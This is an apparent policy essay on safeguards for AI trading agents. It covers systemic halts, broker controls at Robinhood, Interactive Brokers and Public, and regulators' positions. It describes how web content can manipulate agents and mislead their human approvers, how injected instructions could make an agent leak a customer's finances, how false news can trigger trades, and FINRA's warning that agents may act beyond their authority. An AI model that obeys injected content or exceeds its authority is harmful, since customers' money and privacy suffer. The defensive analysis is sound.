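Separating the agent economy from the human economy would keep agents' mistakes from spreading, much as a test account keeps a trading program away from real money. But people want agents to buy real goods and trade real shares. Robinhood's agents already trade in the same market as human investors, so an agent's error can immediately affect people who have never used one.

In a 2026 paper, Google DeepMind researchers classified six types of "traps", or online content designed to manipulate the agents that read it. One type exploits the way agents interact to cause a wider failure, which supports having safeguards that cover many agents at once. Another type targets the person who supervises the agent. Relying on human approval is therefore risky, because an attacker can write an item to mislead the approver as well as the agent.

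A halt for agents would probably have to begin inside a single service. Suppose a new account on a payment network usually receives payments from a few agents a day, and then one receives payments from 5,000 agents within an hour. The network could hold those payments until someone had contacted the recipient and some of the senders. This resembles a trading halt, since the network can detect the unusual pattern and has authority over the payments. Holding the payments would work better than only stopping new ones, because the money would not yet have left.

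Many agents may also do the same thing for a good reason. If thousands of coding agents install an urgent security fix within an hour, stopping them would leave their owners' computers open to attack. Someone would have to decide quickly whether the shared behavior was dangerous, and the price limits that stock exchanges use would not help with that decision.

Attackers could also trigger halts on purpose. If 5,000 similar payments stop a network from serving agents, an attacker who controls enough accounts can shut out everyone else's agents. The network can reduce this risk by holding only payments to the suspicious account. But a narrow halt may miss an attacker who spreads the payments over many accounts.

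Owners may also try to act before a halt begins, as investors might when a stock market nears the limit that triggers one. Agents that keep trying to finish a task could switch to another service, perhaps one with weaker checks. Preventing that would require services to share information about what agents are doing. The Frontier Model Forum says new methods are still needed to monitor agents without invading their users' privacy.

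### What brokers allow

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). It gave each agent a separate trading account, so the agent could spend only what the customer had put there. Customers get a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent by tapping a button. According to Roberts, customers had opened more than 150,000 such accounts by late September, when Robinhood began offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers.

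Robinhood customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, they also review each trade in advance unless they turn this setting off. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing the setting for agents from other companies and that some customers did not have it.

A limit on each trade, like a cap on each news item, doesn't limit the total. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release version for employees testing the product, describes automated tasks that can run as often as once a minute. With a $2,000 limit per trade and no approvals, such a task could spend $20,000 in ten minutes. A daily limit on total spending would prevent this.

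Under the same agreement, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received, though the terms for the public may differ. An EU trading firm's kill switch, by contrast, must be able to cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a connected agent can cancel an open order, so a customer who disconnects the agent may then have to cancel its orders by hand.

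The separate account limits losses, but it doesn't protect private information. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that a connected agent can read the balances, holdings and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns against combining three abilities in one agent: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with outsiders. An agent that connects to Robinhood and reads the news already has the first two. If the customer also lets it send email, an injected instruction could make it reveal their finances without placing a trade.

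At first, customers' agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held. The Information reports that Robinhood soon added options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the balance of the separate account may no longer cap a customer's losses.

Interactive Brokers, a larger international broker, started with a stricter rule. When it launched its connection to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, it told customers that they would approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). The AI could draft instructions, but the company promised in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that these would "never become orders automatically". But by 22 October, customers' AI tools could submit orders without approval for each one, according to *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading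 interface* (Bulusu, 2026).

Public, a US broker, asks customers to approve every condition and action in an agent's plan before the agent starts. A customer might tell it to invest no more than $2,000 each quarter. Customers can later change the plan, pause the agent or shut it down. The company says an agent does only what its customer tells it to do, according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*.

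Approving a plan once is less tiring than approving every trade, and a fixed plan gives the agent less freedom to react to a made-up report of an arrest. But the customer approves the conditions without seeing the information that will later meet them. If the plan is to sell after bad news about a company, a false report can still trigger the sale.

None of these brokers describes a control based on how well other sources support the news behind a trade. Customers can limit the amount or inspect the order, but they have to check for themselves whether the story is true. Roberts reports that agents were transacting on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day by late September. That is about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, though the total may include requests for data. Few customers could investigate even a small share of these transactions.

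### What regulators have said

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). After Robinhood introduced its tools, members of Congress asked the SEC how it would protect investors, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

The SEC's market access rule would not stop an agent from spending $16,000 of the $20,000 available to it, because the order's size and price are ordinary and the customer can pay for it. The rule was well suited to problems like Knight Capital's faulty router, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the news behind an order is true.

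Banks have even less specific guidance. Ren and colleagues explain that US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. The new documents, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, describe AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, and exclude them. This avoids fixing rules too early, but it also leaves each bank to decide how to test an agent whose supplier may update the underlying model at any time.

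ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has taken a firmer position. According to Ren and colleagues, its briefing on algorithmic trading holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from other companies and extends ESMA's expectations about management and explainability to AI. A firm could not excuse a bad trade by blaming the model's supplier.

The UK's FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules, like the EU's, mainly govern how financial firms behave, so they are much better suited to a bank that runs its own trading agent than to a customer who connects an agent to a personal account.

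It is unclear who would pay if a false report misled thousands of customers' agents. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for their agents' trades, and the company says it does not supervise or audit other suppliers' agents. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares its own agents' suggestions and actions to advice from the internet or a friend. The comparison is weaker when the agent can trade, because a friend who passes on a rumour doesn't usually have access to the customer's account.
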